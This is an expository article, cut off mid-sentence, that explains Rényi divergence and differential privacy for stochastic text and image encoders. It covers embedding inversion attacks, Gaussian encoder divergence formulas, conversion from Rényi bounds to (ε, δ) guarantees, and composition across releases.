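# Rényi divergence as a privacy measure for stochastic encoders: worst-case and typical leakage

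## Stochastic encoders and what they can reveal

A stochastic encoder maps an input x, such as a sentence or an image, to a probability distribution q(z|x). Whoever holds the input draws a sample z from that distribution and releases it as the code, which is all an observer sees. A deterministic encoder gives one fixed vector for each input, so anyone who can run it can test a guess about the input by encoding the guess and comparing the result with the released vector. With a stochastic encoder, two different inputs can produce the same code, and the observer may be unable to tell which one did. This is harder to tell when the two inputs' distributions are closer together, and Rényi divergence measures how far apart they are.

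### The Gaussian encoder and the information bottleneck

Stochastic encoders are often Gaussian. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained such an encoder on images of handwritten digits. For each image x, their network outputs a list of means μ(x) and a list of standard deviations σ(x), each with 256 entries in the main experiment. The encoder draws standard normal noise e and releases z = μ(x) + σ(x)·e.

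Suppose a one-dimensional encoder maps input x to a Gaussian with mean 1 and input x' to a Gaussian with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. An observer who sees the code z = 2 has evidence for x, because the density at that code is 0.242 under x and 0.054 under x', a ratio of about 4.5. The code z = 0.5 has the same density under both inputs, so it doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

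Noise makes the encoder's task harder, and training for accuracy alone drives σ towards zero. The information bottleneck is a training objective that counteracts this: it keeps what a task needs in the code and penalises all other information about the input. In its ideal form it maximises I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;X), where Y is the label to predict, I is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another on average) and β sets the price of information about the input. Neural networks make both terms hard to compute, so Alemi and colleagues replaced them with bounds and minimised the average, over training examples, of

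−log d(y|z) + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ r(z) ).

Here d(y|z) is the probability that a decoder gives to the correct label, and the prior r(z) is a fixed standard Gaussian. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the first density to the second over samples from the first. For a one-dimensional code, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and if this holds for every input, the code's distribution does not depend on the input.

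On the digits, the error rate rose sharply once β passed roughly 0.01, because the code no longer held enough information to separate ten classes. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound on the information in the code was about 10 to 100 bits per image. Alemi and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional codes, and at intermediate β the distributions for different images of the same digit overlapped heavily. They remarked, based on the plot and not on a bound, that an outsider would find it difficult to infer which image a code stood for.

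As *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) sets out, the penalty's average over inputs equals I(Z;X) plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, so the average penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information. But both quantities are averages. If one input in 10,000 has a penalty of 1,000 and the rest have almost none, the average is about 0.1, even though the rare input has almost no protection.

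### Embeddings as a substitute for text

Language software commonly represents a text as an embedding, a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Search engines and systems that fetch documents for chatbots store these vectors in databases and use them to compare texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) point out in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that some organisations store only the vectors, for instance to comply with a policy of holding as little data as possible. In other systems, the user's device computes the embedding and sends it to a service provider, so the text itself stays on the device. Song and Raghunathan (2020) warned in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* against assuming that this is safer than sending the text just because a vector looks like meaningless numbers.

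Embeddings are also technically easier to work with because noise is easy to add to a vector, whereas words are discrete and there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a sentence. El Zein and Henderson (2026) propose sharing noisy embeddings for this reason in *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*. They add that recipients can reuse the shared data for several purposes and to train several models.

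Embeddings without added noise give little protection to the text they encode. Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text, an inversion attack that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker collects pairs of texts and embeddings and trains two networks on them. One network turns a stolen embedding into a first guess at the text. The other embeds that guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the wording, for up to five rounds in this test. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of 800 short health-related instructions exactly, ignoring case and whitespace. It recovered 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets.

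The health figure is hard to interpret. The texts were prompts of 60 to 80 characters that contained medical keywords, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes ran no control without the embedding, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the vector and how much from the attacking model's knowledge of ordinary English. But their search took little compute and ran for five rounds, and a longer search might recover more. Newer attacks also need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method by Kim and colleagues in which a language model proposes sentences and the attacker scores them by querying the victim's embedder, without leaked pairs or prior training.

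An attacker may want less than the full text. Song and Raghunathan guessed who had written a sentence from its embedding after seeing only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, produce one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), which El Zein and Henderson say makes the privacy risk greater than with a single vector. *ctELM* (2026) cites work by Kugler and colleagues that recovered text from the token vectors of BERT, a widely used encoder.

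### Differential privacy

Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, since a better attack may come along. Differential privacy (DP), which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, restricts the mechanism that produces the output and so makes no assumption about the attack. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, give the standard definition. A randomised mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent inputs x and x' and every set S of possible outputs,

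Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x') ∈ S] + δ.

The condition must also hold with x and x' swapped. When δ = 0, the guarantee is pure ε-DP. A small ε keeps the two output distributions close together, and ε = 0 makes them identical, so the output is useless.

Adjacent inputs are the pairs that the guarantee makes hard to tell apart, and the same ε can mean very different things under different definitions of adjacency. Two datasets are usually called adjacent when one has a record that the other lacks or, under another common definition, when they have equal size and differ in one record. Text allows more freedom in the choice. El Zein and Henderson mention earlier work by Sun and colleagues that treats two sentences as adjacent when they differ in at most five consecutive words. Suppose an encoder satisfies pure ε-DP for such pairs. Replacing every word of a twenty-word sentence takes four changes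 of five words, so the guarantee for the whole sentence weakens to 4ε.

The amount of noise needed also depends on who adds it. In the central setting, a trusted curator holds everyone's raw data and releases a noisy result. In the local setting, each person randomises their own record before sharing it, and every pair of records is adjacent. Local DP removes the need for a trusted curator but makes the result less accurate. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of estimating the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100. One person can shift that average by at most 0.01 years, so a curator who wants ε = 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 years. If each person randomises their own age instead, the same ε requires noise with a standard deviation of about 283 years per person, and averaging over 10,000 people still leaves an error of about 2.8 years.

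A stochastic encoder that releases one code per text belongs to the local setting, so El Zein and Henderson treat every input as adjacent to every other. This requirement is strict, because even a soup recipe and a note about a diagnosis must produce codes with nearly the same distribution.

### The input and the training records

An encoder can leak information through its codes and its weights. A code can reveal the input just encoded, as in the inversion attacks above, and the weights can reveal training records even if no one encodes them again. Song and Raghunathan also tested for this second kind of leakage, with an attack that guesses whether a given text was in the training data. The attack beat random guessing by about 30%.

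Separate guarantees address these leaks. Local DP protects the input, with the encoder as the mechanism and the code as its output. To protect the training records, developers must make the training algorithm differentially private, with the training set as its input and the weights as its output. The usual method is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each gradient and adds noise during training.

Neither guarantee implies the other. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* classifies running a DP-trained model as a step that preserves the guarantee for the training data, but this guarantee does not cover text that a user later feeds into the model, because that text was not in the training data. An encoder trained with DP-SGD can be deterministic and reveal each new input. Conversely, an encoder can emit very noisy codes while its weights retain a training record.

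### Privacy loss as a change in log-odds

For a particular code z and a pair of inputs, the privacy loss is

L(z) = log [ q(z|x) / q(z|x') ],

with natural logarithms throughout. It says how strongly z favours x over x'. Suppose an observer already knows that the input was one of these two and holds some prior belief about which. Bayes' rule gives the belief after seeing z:

Pr(x|z) / Pr(x'|z) = [ q(z|x) / q(z|x') ] · [ Pr(x) / Pr(x') ].

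The overall probability of z appears in both posteriors and cancels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + L(z).

So the privacy loss is exactly the amount by which the code shifts the observer's log-odds. In the Gaussian example L(z) = z − ½, so the code z = 2 has a loss of 1.5. After seeing this code, an observer who began at even odds assigns x a probability of 82%, and one who began at odds of 1 to 100 assigns it about 4%.

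Pure ε-DP keeps L(z) at or below ε for every code and every adjacent pair. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds are then at most e^ε to 1, and the chance that a guess is correct is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 1/(1 + e^−ε). An observer who starts from a long shot stays further from certainty:

| ε | Cap from even odds | Cap from a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
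| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 99.33% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% |

Triastcyn and Faltings (2019), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning*, use the even-odds figures to argue that many published guarantees are weaker than they sound. In their example, an attacker sees a noisy average of a small town's incomes and wants to know whether one very rich person lives there. At ε = 5, the definition allows the attacker to be right more than 99% of the time, which they call "hardly better than no guarantee at all".

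Randomised response, an old survey technique, attains the cap. It reports a yes-or-no answer truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise, so an observer who believes the report is right with exactly that probability. Many mechanisms protect privacy better than their ε suggests, though. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) consider two independent randomised responses to the same question. Their combined maximum privacy loss is 2ε, but when the two reports disagree, they cancel out and the odds do not change. The privacy loss is random because the code is random, and ε records only the largest possible loss.

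### Gaussian codes, δ and post-processing

For a Gaussian encoder, that largest value is infinite. In the example, L(z) = z − ½ grows without limit as z does, so no finite ε gives pure DP. But large losses are rare. When x is the true input, the loss is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and it exceeds 2 about 6.7% of the time.

The parameter δ counts only the part of a code's probability under x that exceeds e^ε times its probability under x', so a code whose privacy loss is slightly above ε adds little to δ. This makes δ different from the probability that the loss exceeds ε, though people often confuse the two, as Kifer and colleagues explain. In the example, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives δ ≈ 0.021 at ε = 2, less than a third of the 6.7% probability that the loss exceeds 2. However, δ does cap the probability of an infinite loss, which occurs when a code could have come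 from x but never from x'. Gaussian codes with non-zero variance have no such outcomes.

The 0.021 also depends on the means being one standard deviation apart. The standard Gaussian mechanism scales its noise to the largest distance between the means for any adjacent pair of inputs. A trained encoder computes a separate mean and variance for each input, and unless its designer limits them, some pair of output distributions may lie much further apart than any pair in the test data.

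Differential privacy is closed under post-processing, so any computation on the code that has no other access to the input keeps the same ε and δ. If g is a fixed function of the code, then g(z) falls in a set S exactly when z falls in the set of codes that g maps into S, and the definition already covers that set. A randomised g is a random choice among fixed functions, so the result also holds for it. Inversion networks are a form of post-processing, so the guarantee covers them too, including any built in the future. However, the guarantee applies to a single release. If someone publishes k independent codes for the same text, the privacy losses add up, and under pure DP the bound rises to kε.

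The probability of a large privacy loss lacks this stability. With two randomised responses at ε = 1, the loss exceeds ½ with probability 53%. Discarding the second response can only destroy information, yet it raises this probability to 73%, because the second response can no longer contradict the first. A usable summary of the privacy loss has to depend on the whole distribution, give due weight to rare large values and never increase when someone merely processes the code. Rényi divergence meets all three conditions.

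## Rényi divergence and what its order measures

The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced his divergence in 1961 as a generalisation of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares two probability distributions P and Q and has an adjustable parameter α, the order. For an encoder, P is the distribution of codes for the input x, and Q is the distribution for an alternative input x'. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the definition

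D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log ∫ P(z)^α Q(z)^(1−α) dz,

where P(z) and Q(z) are densities. Privacy work mostly uses orders above 1.

### The link to privacy loss

The product inside the integral equals P(z) · [P(z)/Q(z)]^(α−1), and the ratio P(z)/Q(z) is e^L(z), where L is the privacy loss. So the integral is an average over codes drawn from P, and

(α − 1) · D_α(P‖Q) = log E[ e^((α−1)L(z)) ], with z drawn from P.

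To compute the divergence, one multiplies the loss of each code by α − 1, exponentiates the product, and averages over the codes that x produces. One then takes the logarithm of the average and divides by α − 1 to return to the scale of the loss. The multiplier α − 1 is the moment parameter λ, but El Zein and Henderson write λ for the order α itself, as does the blog post *Great but Manageable Expectations* (2019), which derives the same identity. Their λ = 1.1 is therefore an order of 1.1 and a moment parameter of 0.1.

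This average runs only over the encoder's noise, with the two inputs fixed, so each pair of inputs has its own divergence. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, defined a privacy guarantee by bounding the divergence of the worst pair. A mechanism satisfies Rényi differential privacy (RDP) of order α if D_α is at most ε for every adjacent pair, whichever input comes first.

### The order as a choice of average

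A code multiplies the observer's odds by e^L, and the order α determines how to average this factor. According to *Averaging risk*, which Damien Desfontaines wrote as Ted, e^D is the geometric mean of the factor as α approaches 1, the arithmetic mean at order 2, the quadratic mean at order 3, and the maximum at order infinity. For a made-up mechanism whose factor is 150 nearly a third of the time and smaller otherwise, these four averages are about 30, 68.5, 90.4 and 150.

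The formula divides by zero at α = 1, so the value there is defined as a limit, which is the KL divergence, the mean of L itself. This mean can be small even when L has a small probability of being very large. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of codes with density e^(−2|z|) under x and a standard normal density under x'. The mean loss is only about 0.17, but the divergence is infinite at every order above 1 because the first density has much heavier tails. *Rényi Divergences in Central Limit Theorems* (2025) notes that the KL divergence of a distribution from a normal is finite whenever that distribution has finite variance and entropy. For the divergence to be finite at any higher order, the distribution's tails must also shrink about as fast as a Gaussian's.

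At infinite order, D_∞ is the largest loss that any code can have. Pure ε-DP is therefore equivalent to D_∞ ≤ ε for every adjacent pair.

A table of three mechanisms shows how much the choice matters. The first is randomised response with ε = 1, and the second is a Gaussian encoder whose means for x and x' lie one standard deviation apart. The third is an invented encoder that adds a pattern to the code once in 1,000 runs on x but only once in a billion runs on x', and otherwise treats the two inputs alike. Its loss is log(1,000,000), or 13.8, when the pattern appears and about −0.001 when it doesn't.

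| Order | Randomised response | Gaussian encoder | Telltale pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 5.00 | 13.0 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | ∞ | 13.8 |

The third encoder has by far the lowest divergence of the three at order 1.1 and by far the highest at order 2. This is because 999 codes in 1,000 reveal almost nothing about x, while the remaining one multiplies the odds by a million. The divergence mostly reflects the typical code at low orders and the most revealing codes at high orders.

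An (ε, δ) guarantee allows infinite losses with probability up to δ, but a finite Rényi divergence of any order α above 1 rules them out. If any code has an infinite loss, the average of e^((α−1)L) is infinite, however rare that code is.

### Monotonicity, processing and additivity

The values in each column of the table rise with the order, and D_α never falls as α increases for any pair of distributions. Mironov's short proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. For orders α < β, both above 1, set r = (α−1)/(β−1), which lies between 0 and 1. Raising a positive number to the power r is a concave operation, so

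E[e^((α−1)L)] = E[(e^((β−1)L))^r] ≤ (E[e^((β−1)L)])^r.

Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives D_α ≤ D_β. The two sides are equal only when the loss is the same for every code that x produces, in which case all the averages equal that loss.

A bound at one order therefore also holds at all lower orders but does not limit the divergence at higher ones. Pure ε-DP implies a bound of ε at every order, so RDP of any finite order is a weaker requirement than pure ε-DP, as *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression* (2025) points out.

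No computation on the code can increase the divergence, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If a computation merges several codes into one output, the output's likelihood ratio is the average of the codes' ratios, weighted by their probabilities under x'. The divergence depends on the average, also under x', of the ratio raised to the power α. This power is convex for α > 1, so averaging the ratios first cannot increase the result. Random processing adds no information either, because its random choices follow the same rule whichever input produced the code.

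In the earlier example of two randomised responses, discarding one made a loss above ½ more likely but lowered the order-2 divergence from 1.47 to 0.74.

The divergence halves because divergences of the same order add up over independent parts of a code. If the encoder draws each coordinate independently given the input, the total loss L is the sum of the coordinates' losses, so e^((α−1)L) is a product of independent factors. Its mean is the product of their means, and the logarithm turns this into a sum. Mironov proves that bounds also add when a later release depends on the outcome of an earlier one. Two bounds at different orders can't be added directly, but by monotonicity the higher-order bound also holds at the lower order, where the two can be added.

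Additivity also means that negligible leakage in each coordinate can add up to considerable leakage in the whole code. If the means of two inputs differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 256 coordinates, the order-2 divergence is 0.01 per coordinate and 2.56 in total.

*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) proves that a measure must be a weighted combination of Rényi divergences if it is additive, obeys the data-processing inequality and stays finite whenever the loss is bounded. The combination may mix orders and directions. So someone who wants a measure with these properties mainly has to decide which orders to weight.

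### Gaussian codes with equal noise

Take the encoder from the previous section, with codes from N(1, 1) for x and N(0, 1) for x', where the second number is the variance. Completing the square gives

P(z)^α Q(z)^(1−α) = e^(α(α−1)/2) · (density of N(α, 1) at z).

A density integrates to 1, so only the first factor remains, and D_α = α/2. For means a distance Δ apart and a common standard deviation σ, the same calculation gives

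D_α = αΔ² / (2σ²).

Doubling the distance between the means quadruples the divergence, and doubling the noise divides it by four.

The distribution of the loss leads to the same answer. For equal-variance Gaussians, L is itself normal, with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ². When Δ = σ, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1. For any normal loss, the log of E[e^(λL)] is λ times the mean plus λ²/2 times the variance. Dividing by λ = α − 1 gives

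D_α = mean + (α − 1) · variance/2 = 0.5 + (α − 1)/2 = α/2.

Order 1 therefore counts only the mean of the loss, and each further unit of order adds half its variance.

Because of the N(α, 1) factor, the integral depends mostly on codes near z = α. At order 2, these are codes near z = 2, which x produces quite often. At order 10, they are near z = 10, nine standard deviations above the mean for x, and x produces a code that high about once in 10¹⁹ draws. Analysts therefore can't estimate the order-10 divergence by sampling codes and averaging, and need the closed form or a proven bound.

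The formula extends to many coordinates by addition. When coordinate i has the same standard deviation σᵢ for both inputs, *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (2025) gives the total as α/2 times the sum of Δᵢ²/σᵢ², where Δᵢ is the difference between the means in that coordinate. If all the σᵢ are equal, the total depends on the means only through the straight-line distance between the two mean vectors. A designer can then bound the divergence for the worst pair of inputs just by limiting that distance.

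Rényi divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For Gaussians with unit variance and means 0, 1 and 2, the order-2 divergence is 1 between neighbours but 4 between the outer pair, more than the sum of the two steps. The earlier chain of four edits weakens a pure ε guarantee to 4ε, but it can weaken a Rényi guarantee by more than a factor of four. If each edit shifts a Gaussian's mean by the same amount in the same direction, the divergence after four edits is 16 times the divergence after one.

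### Noise that depends on the input

When the standard deviation depends on the input, the two distributions differ in width as well as position. For this case van Erven and Harremoës give

D_α( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(μ', σ'²) ) = α(μ − μ')² / (2σ_α²) + 1/(1 − α) · log[ σ_α / (σ^(1−α) · σ'^α) ],

where σ_α² = ασ'² + (1 − α)σ². The formula holds only if σ_α² is positive. Fitzsimons (2026), in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, proves that for α > 1 the divergence is infinite in every other case. When σ = σ', the second term vanishes and the equal-noise formula returns.

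For orders above 1, the factor 1 − α is negative, so a larger variance in the first distribution lowers σ_α². If σ² = 1 and σ'² = 0.4, then σ_α² = 1 − 0.6α, which is 0.34 at order 1.1 and zero at order 5/3. The divergence is therefore finite at order 1.1 and infinite from order 5/3 upwards, whatever the means are.

The loss shows why. With both means at zero,

L(z) = 0.75z² − 0.458,

and the density of z under x falls like e^(−z²/2). The average of e^((α−1)L) therefore involves e^(0.75(α−1)z²) · e^(−0.5z²), and this product shrinks at large z only if 0.75(α − 1) < 0.5, that is, if α < 5/3. Beyond that order, the exponentiated loss grows faster than the codes become rare.

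In this example, the two inputs' code distributions have the same mean, so the observer learns only from their difference in variance. A code far from zero is evidence for x, the input with the wider distribution. About one in 370 codes from x lies beyond ±3, and such a code multiplies the odds in favour of x by at least 540.

This barely shows at low orders. With unequal variances, the divergence is 0.29 at order 1 and 0.35 at order 1.1, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for the equal-noise encoder with means one standard deviation apart. Yet a loss above 10 occurs about once in 5,300 codes with unequal variances and about once in 10²¹ with equal ones. The loss has no upper limit in either encoder, but with unequal variances its tail falls only exponentially, roughly like e^(−2t/3) for a loss of t. A finite value at order 1.1 doesn't distinguish these tails, but at order 2 the divergence is infinite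 with unequal variances and 1 with equal ones.

The condition is easier to apply as a limit on the ratio of variances. If σ² is R times σ'² and R is greater than 1, the divergence is finite only for orders below R/(R − 1). At a ratio of 2, the divergence is infinite for order 2 and above. At a ratio of 11, it is infinite for order 1.1 and above, and 1.1 is the order El Zein and Henderson use for their reported results. Since divergences add across coordinates and none is negative, one coordinate over the limit makes the total infinite.

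Small differences in variance can add up even when every term is finite. Suppose an encoder gives two inputs the same mean in each of 256 coordinates, but the variance is 1 for the first input and 0.9 for the second. Each coordinate adds only 0.0062 to the divergence at order 2, but the total is 1.6, which is more than for the one-dimensional encoder with means one standard deviation apart.

Training with an information bottleneck doesn't enforce the limit. Its usual penalty is a KL divergence, which is always finite between two Gaussians with non-zero variance because σ_α² reduces to σ'² at order 1. *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures* (2022) instead includes in its training objective a Rényi divergence between the encoder's output and a Gaussian prior. At order 2 and with a prior of variance 1, this term is finite only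 if the encoder's variance is below 2. But the term compares the output for each input with the prior, not with the output for another input. Outputs with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 both meet this condition, yet the order-2 divergence from the first to the second is infinite.

Designers can avoid the problem by giving every input the same noise, or reduce it with a noise floor, a fixed variance added for all inputs. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) analyses zero-mean Gaussians with variances f + v² and f + w², where f is the floor and v and w differ by at most Δ. The largest divergence over all such pairs is finite only if f exceeds α(α − 1)Δ². For Δ = 1, the floor must exceed 0.11 at order 1.1, 2 at order 2 and 90 at order 10.

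### The two directions

Rényi divergence of any order above 1 generally changes when P and Q swap places, because the average then runs over codes from the other input. Equal-variance Gaussians are an exception, since their formula depends only on the squared distance. For the variances 1 and 0.4 with equal means, the directions differ greatly:

| Order | Wide to narrow | Narrow to wide |
|---|---|---|
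| 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 2 | ∞ | 0.22 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 0.46 |

The narrow distribution rarely produces codes far from zero, and a code near zero is at most 1.6 times as likely under the narrow distribution as under the wide one. So an observer learns little when the true input is the one with the narrow distribution. When the other input is the true one, the observer sometimes sees a code far from zero, which identifies the input almost with certainty.

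A calculation in only one direction can therefore miss the failure. Fitzsimons examines a proposal to publish a group's size n with Gaussian noise of standard deviation proportional to n, so that larger groups get more protection. An earlier one-sided analysis by Achraf Azize had found a leakage term that shrinks like 1/n², which suggested that the idea worked. In the reverse direction, from n + 1 members to n, the divergence is infinite at orders of (n + 1)²/(2n + 1) and above, or about 5.8 for a group of ten. Fitzsimons repairs the design by adding noise to the logarithm of the count plus a constant, with the same variance for every group size. Converting the result back to a count is post-processing, so it can't increase the divergence.

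The direction also matters when checking published formulas. El Zein and Henderson cite van Erven and Harremoës for the divergence between two Gaussian token vectors, but their printed formula swaps the two variances. It multiplies the first distribution's variance by the order and the second's by one minus the order, which gives the divergence from the second distribution to the first. For a purely Gaussian encoder, the swap doesn't affect a maximum over all pairs, because that maximum covers both directions, but it can change an average over alternatives to a fixed x. It can also change the maximum for their main model, whose formula combines the reversed Gaussian term with a token-weight term in the original direction.

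## From a Rényi bound to a differential privacy guarantee

A Rényi bound limits an average over codes, while an (ε, δ) guarantee limits how much more probable any set of codes can be under one input than under another. Privacy claims are usually stated as (ε, δ) guarantees, so researchers who work with Rényi divergence convert their results at the end. The order of the Rényi divergence strongly affects how informative the converted guarantee is.

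### Rényi DP and zero-concentrated DP

The ε in the definition of Rényi DP (RDP) bounds a divergence and can't be used as the ε of an (ε, δ) guarantee. A mechanism has a different bound at each order, so *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2020) treats the bound as a function of the order. For a given pair of inputs, the exact divergences at all orders determine the full distribution of the privacy loss, which the divergence at a single order does not.

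Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, replaced the curve with a straight line. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy (ρ-zCDP) if, for every adjacent pair and every order above 1,

D_α ≤ ρα.

A Gaussian encoder with equal noise for all inputs meets this definition with equality when ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is now the largest distance between two means. Under the definition, the privacy loss behaves roughly like a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, or better. The probability that the loss exceeds ρ + t is at most e^(−t²/(4ρ)).

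A single number is convenient, but *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the line can lose information when the noise isn't Gaussian. Bun and Steinke prove that pure ε-DP implies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. For randomised response with ε = 1, the resulting line allows a divergence of up to 5 at order 10, but the true value is 0.97.

zCDP also demands a finite bound at every order, which some Gaussian encoders can't meet. An encoder that produces the earlier pair of distributions with equal means and variances 1 and 0.4 satisfies zCDP for no value of ρ, because that pair's divergence is infinite from order 5/3 upwards.

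### The conversion and its proof

Fix two adjacent inputs x and x', an order α above 1 and a threshold ε. Let P and Q be their code distributions, and let L be the privacy loss of a code drawn from P. Any set S of codes splits into codes with a loss of at most ε and codes with a larger loss, so

P(S) ≤ P(S and L ≤ ε) + P(L > ε).

Each code in the first group is at most e^ε times as likely under P as under Q, because L is the logarithm of that ratio. The first group's probability is therefore at most e^ε · Q(S), and

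P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + P(L > ε).

This is the (ε, δ) inequality with P(L > ε) in place of δ, so it remains to bound that probability. The loss exceeds ε exactly when e^((α−1)L) exceeds e^((α−1)ε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold:

P(L > ε) ≤ E[e^((α−1)L)] / e^((α−1)ε).

The mean equals e^((α−1)D_α) by the definition of the divergence, which gives

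P(L > ε) ≤ e^((α−1)(D_α − ε)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε yields

ε = D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

RDP bounds D_α for every adjacent pair in both directions, so the same ε and δ hold for all of them. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020) give this derivation in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*. Mironov reached the same formula by another route and proved the slightly stronger result that P(S) is at most the larger of e^ε · Q(S) and δ, rather than their sum.

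The second term of the formula is added to the Rényi bound and depends only on δ and the order. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ln(1/δ) is 11.5, so this term is 115 at order 1.1, 11.5 at order 2 and 1.3 at order 10.

### One encoder at several orders

Take the Gaussian encoder whose means for two inputs lie one standard deviation apart, so that Δ = σ and D_α = α/2. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the conversion gives:

| Order | D_α | Surcharge | ε |
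|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 115.13 | 115.7 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 11.51 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 5.76 | 7.3 |
| 5.8 | 2.90 | 2.40 | 5.30 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.28 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.61 | 10.6 |

All six rows give valid guarantees for the same encoder, and the smallest ε is the most informative. As the order rises, the divergence grows and the term added by the conversion shrinks. Their sum is smallest at order 1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)), or about 5.8. Bun and Steinke's general formula for ρ-zCDP, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), uses this optimal order and also gives 5.30 at ρ = ½.

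For Gaussian noise the exact answer is available too. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, restate the formula. With μ = Δ/σ and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the smallest valid δ for a given ε is

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

At μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 4.38, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 80. An ε of 5.30 corresponds to a factor of 200. The order-1.1 figure corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁰, which amounts to no protection.

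A low order can also rank two encoders wrongly. The next table compares this encoder with the pair of distributions with equal means but variances of 1 and 0.4, again at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| | Equal noise, means σ apart | Variances 1 and 0.4, equal means |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at order 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| ε from order 1.1 | 115.7 | 115.5 |
| ε from the best order | 5.30 | 20.0 |
| Exact ε | 4.38 | 13.4 |

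The actual ε is three times as large for the unequal variances, because their privacy loss has a much heavier tail, but the order-1.1 figures make them look slightly safer. The surcharge makes up over 99% of both figures, so they depend almost entirely on the chosen δ and order rather than on the encoders.

### Composition

Rényi divergences of independent releases add at a fixed order, so releasing k independent codes of one input multiplies the divergence by k. For Gaussian codes, the factor arises because an observer can average the k codes, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k and so multiplies Δ²/σ² by k. A designer can avoid this increase by encoding a text once, storing the code and returning it on each request, because a copy adds no information.

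Mironov's proof also covers a second release that depends on the first. The exponentiated divergence for the pair of outputs is a double integral, with the inner integral over the second output. If the second release has a bound of b for every value of the first output, the inner integral is at most e^((α−1)b). This constant factors out, and the remaining integral is at most e^((α−1)a) if the first release has a bound of a. The two releases together therefore have a bound of a + b.

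Adding the divergences of several releases and converting the total once gives a much smaller ε than converting each release and adding the results. For ten codes from the equal-noise encoder, the total divergence is 5α, and the best conversion gives ε = 20.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The exact ε at that δ is 17.9. Adding ten separate guarantees of (4.38, 10⁻⁵) gives ε = 43.8 and δ = 10⁻⁴.

The US Census Bureau's figures for its 2020 redistricting data are a milder case. The Bureau accounted for its noise with zCDP, using ρ ≈ 2.56 for data on persons and 0.07 for data on housing units. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these convert to ε = 17.14 and 2.47. The Bureau's press release gave an overall ε of 19.61, which Terada and colleagues reproduce by adding the two converted values. Adding the two ρ values first and converting once gives 17.44.

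The best order also falls as the number of released codes grows. For the equal-noise encoder, it is 5.8 for one code and 2.5 for ten. Order 1.1 becomes best only after about 2,300 codes, when ε is close to 1,400. An analyst who doesn't know the number of releases in advance therefore can't choose a single order.

Abadi and colleagues met this problem in training with DP-SGD, which makes thousands of noisy updates. Their moments accountant, published in 2016, adds up the logarithm of E[e^(λL)] for a preset list of moment parameters λ = α − 1, and picks the best one at the end. Wang and colleagues removed the preset list by storing the curve as a formula and minimising

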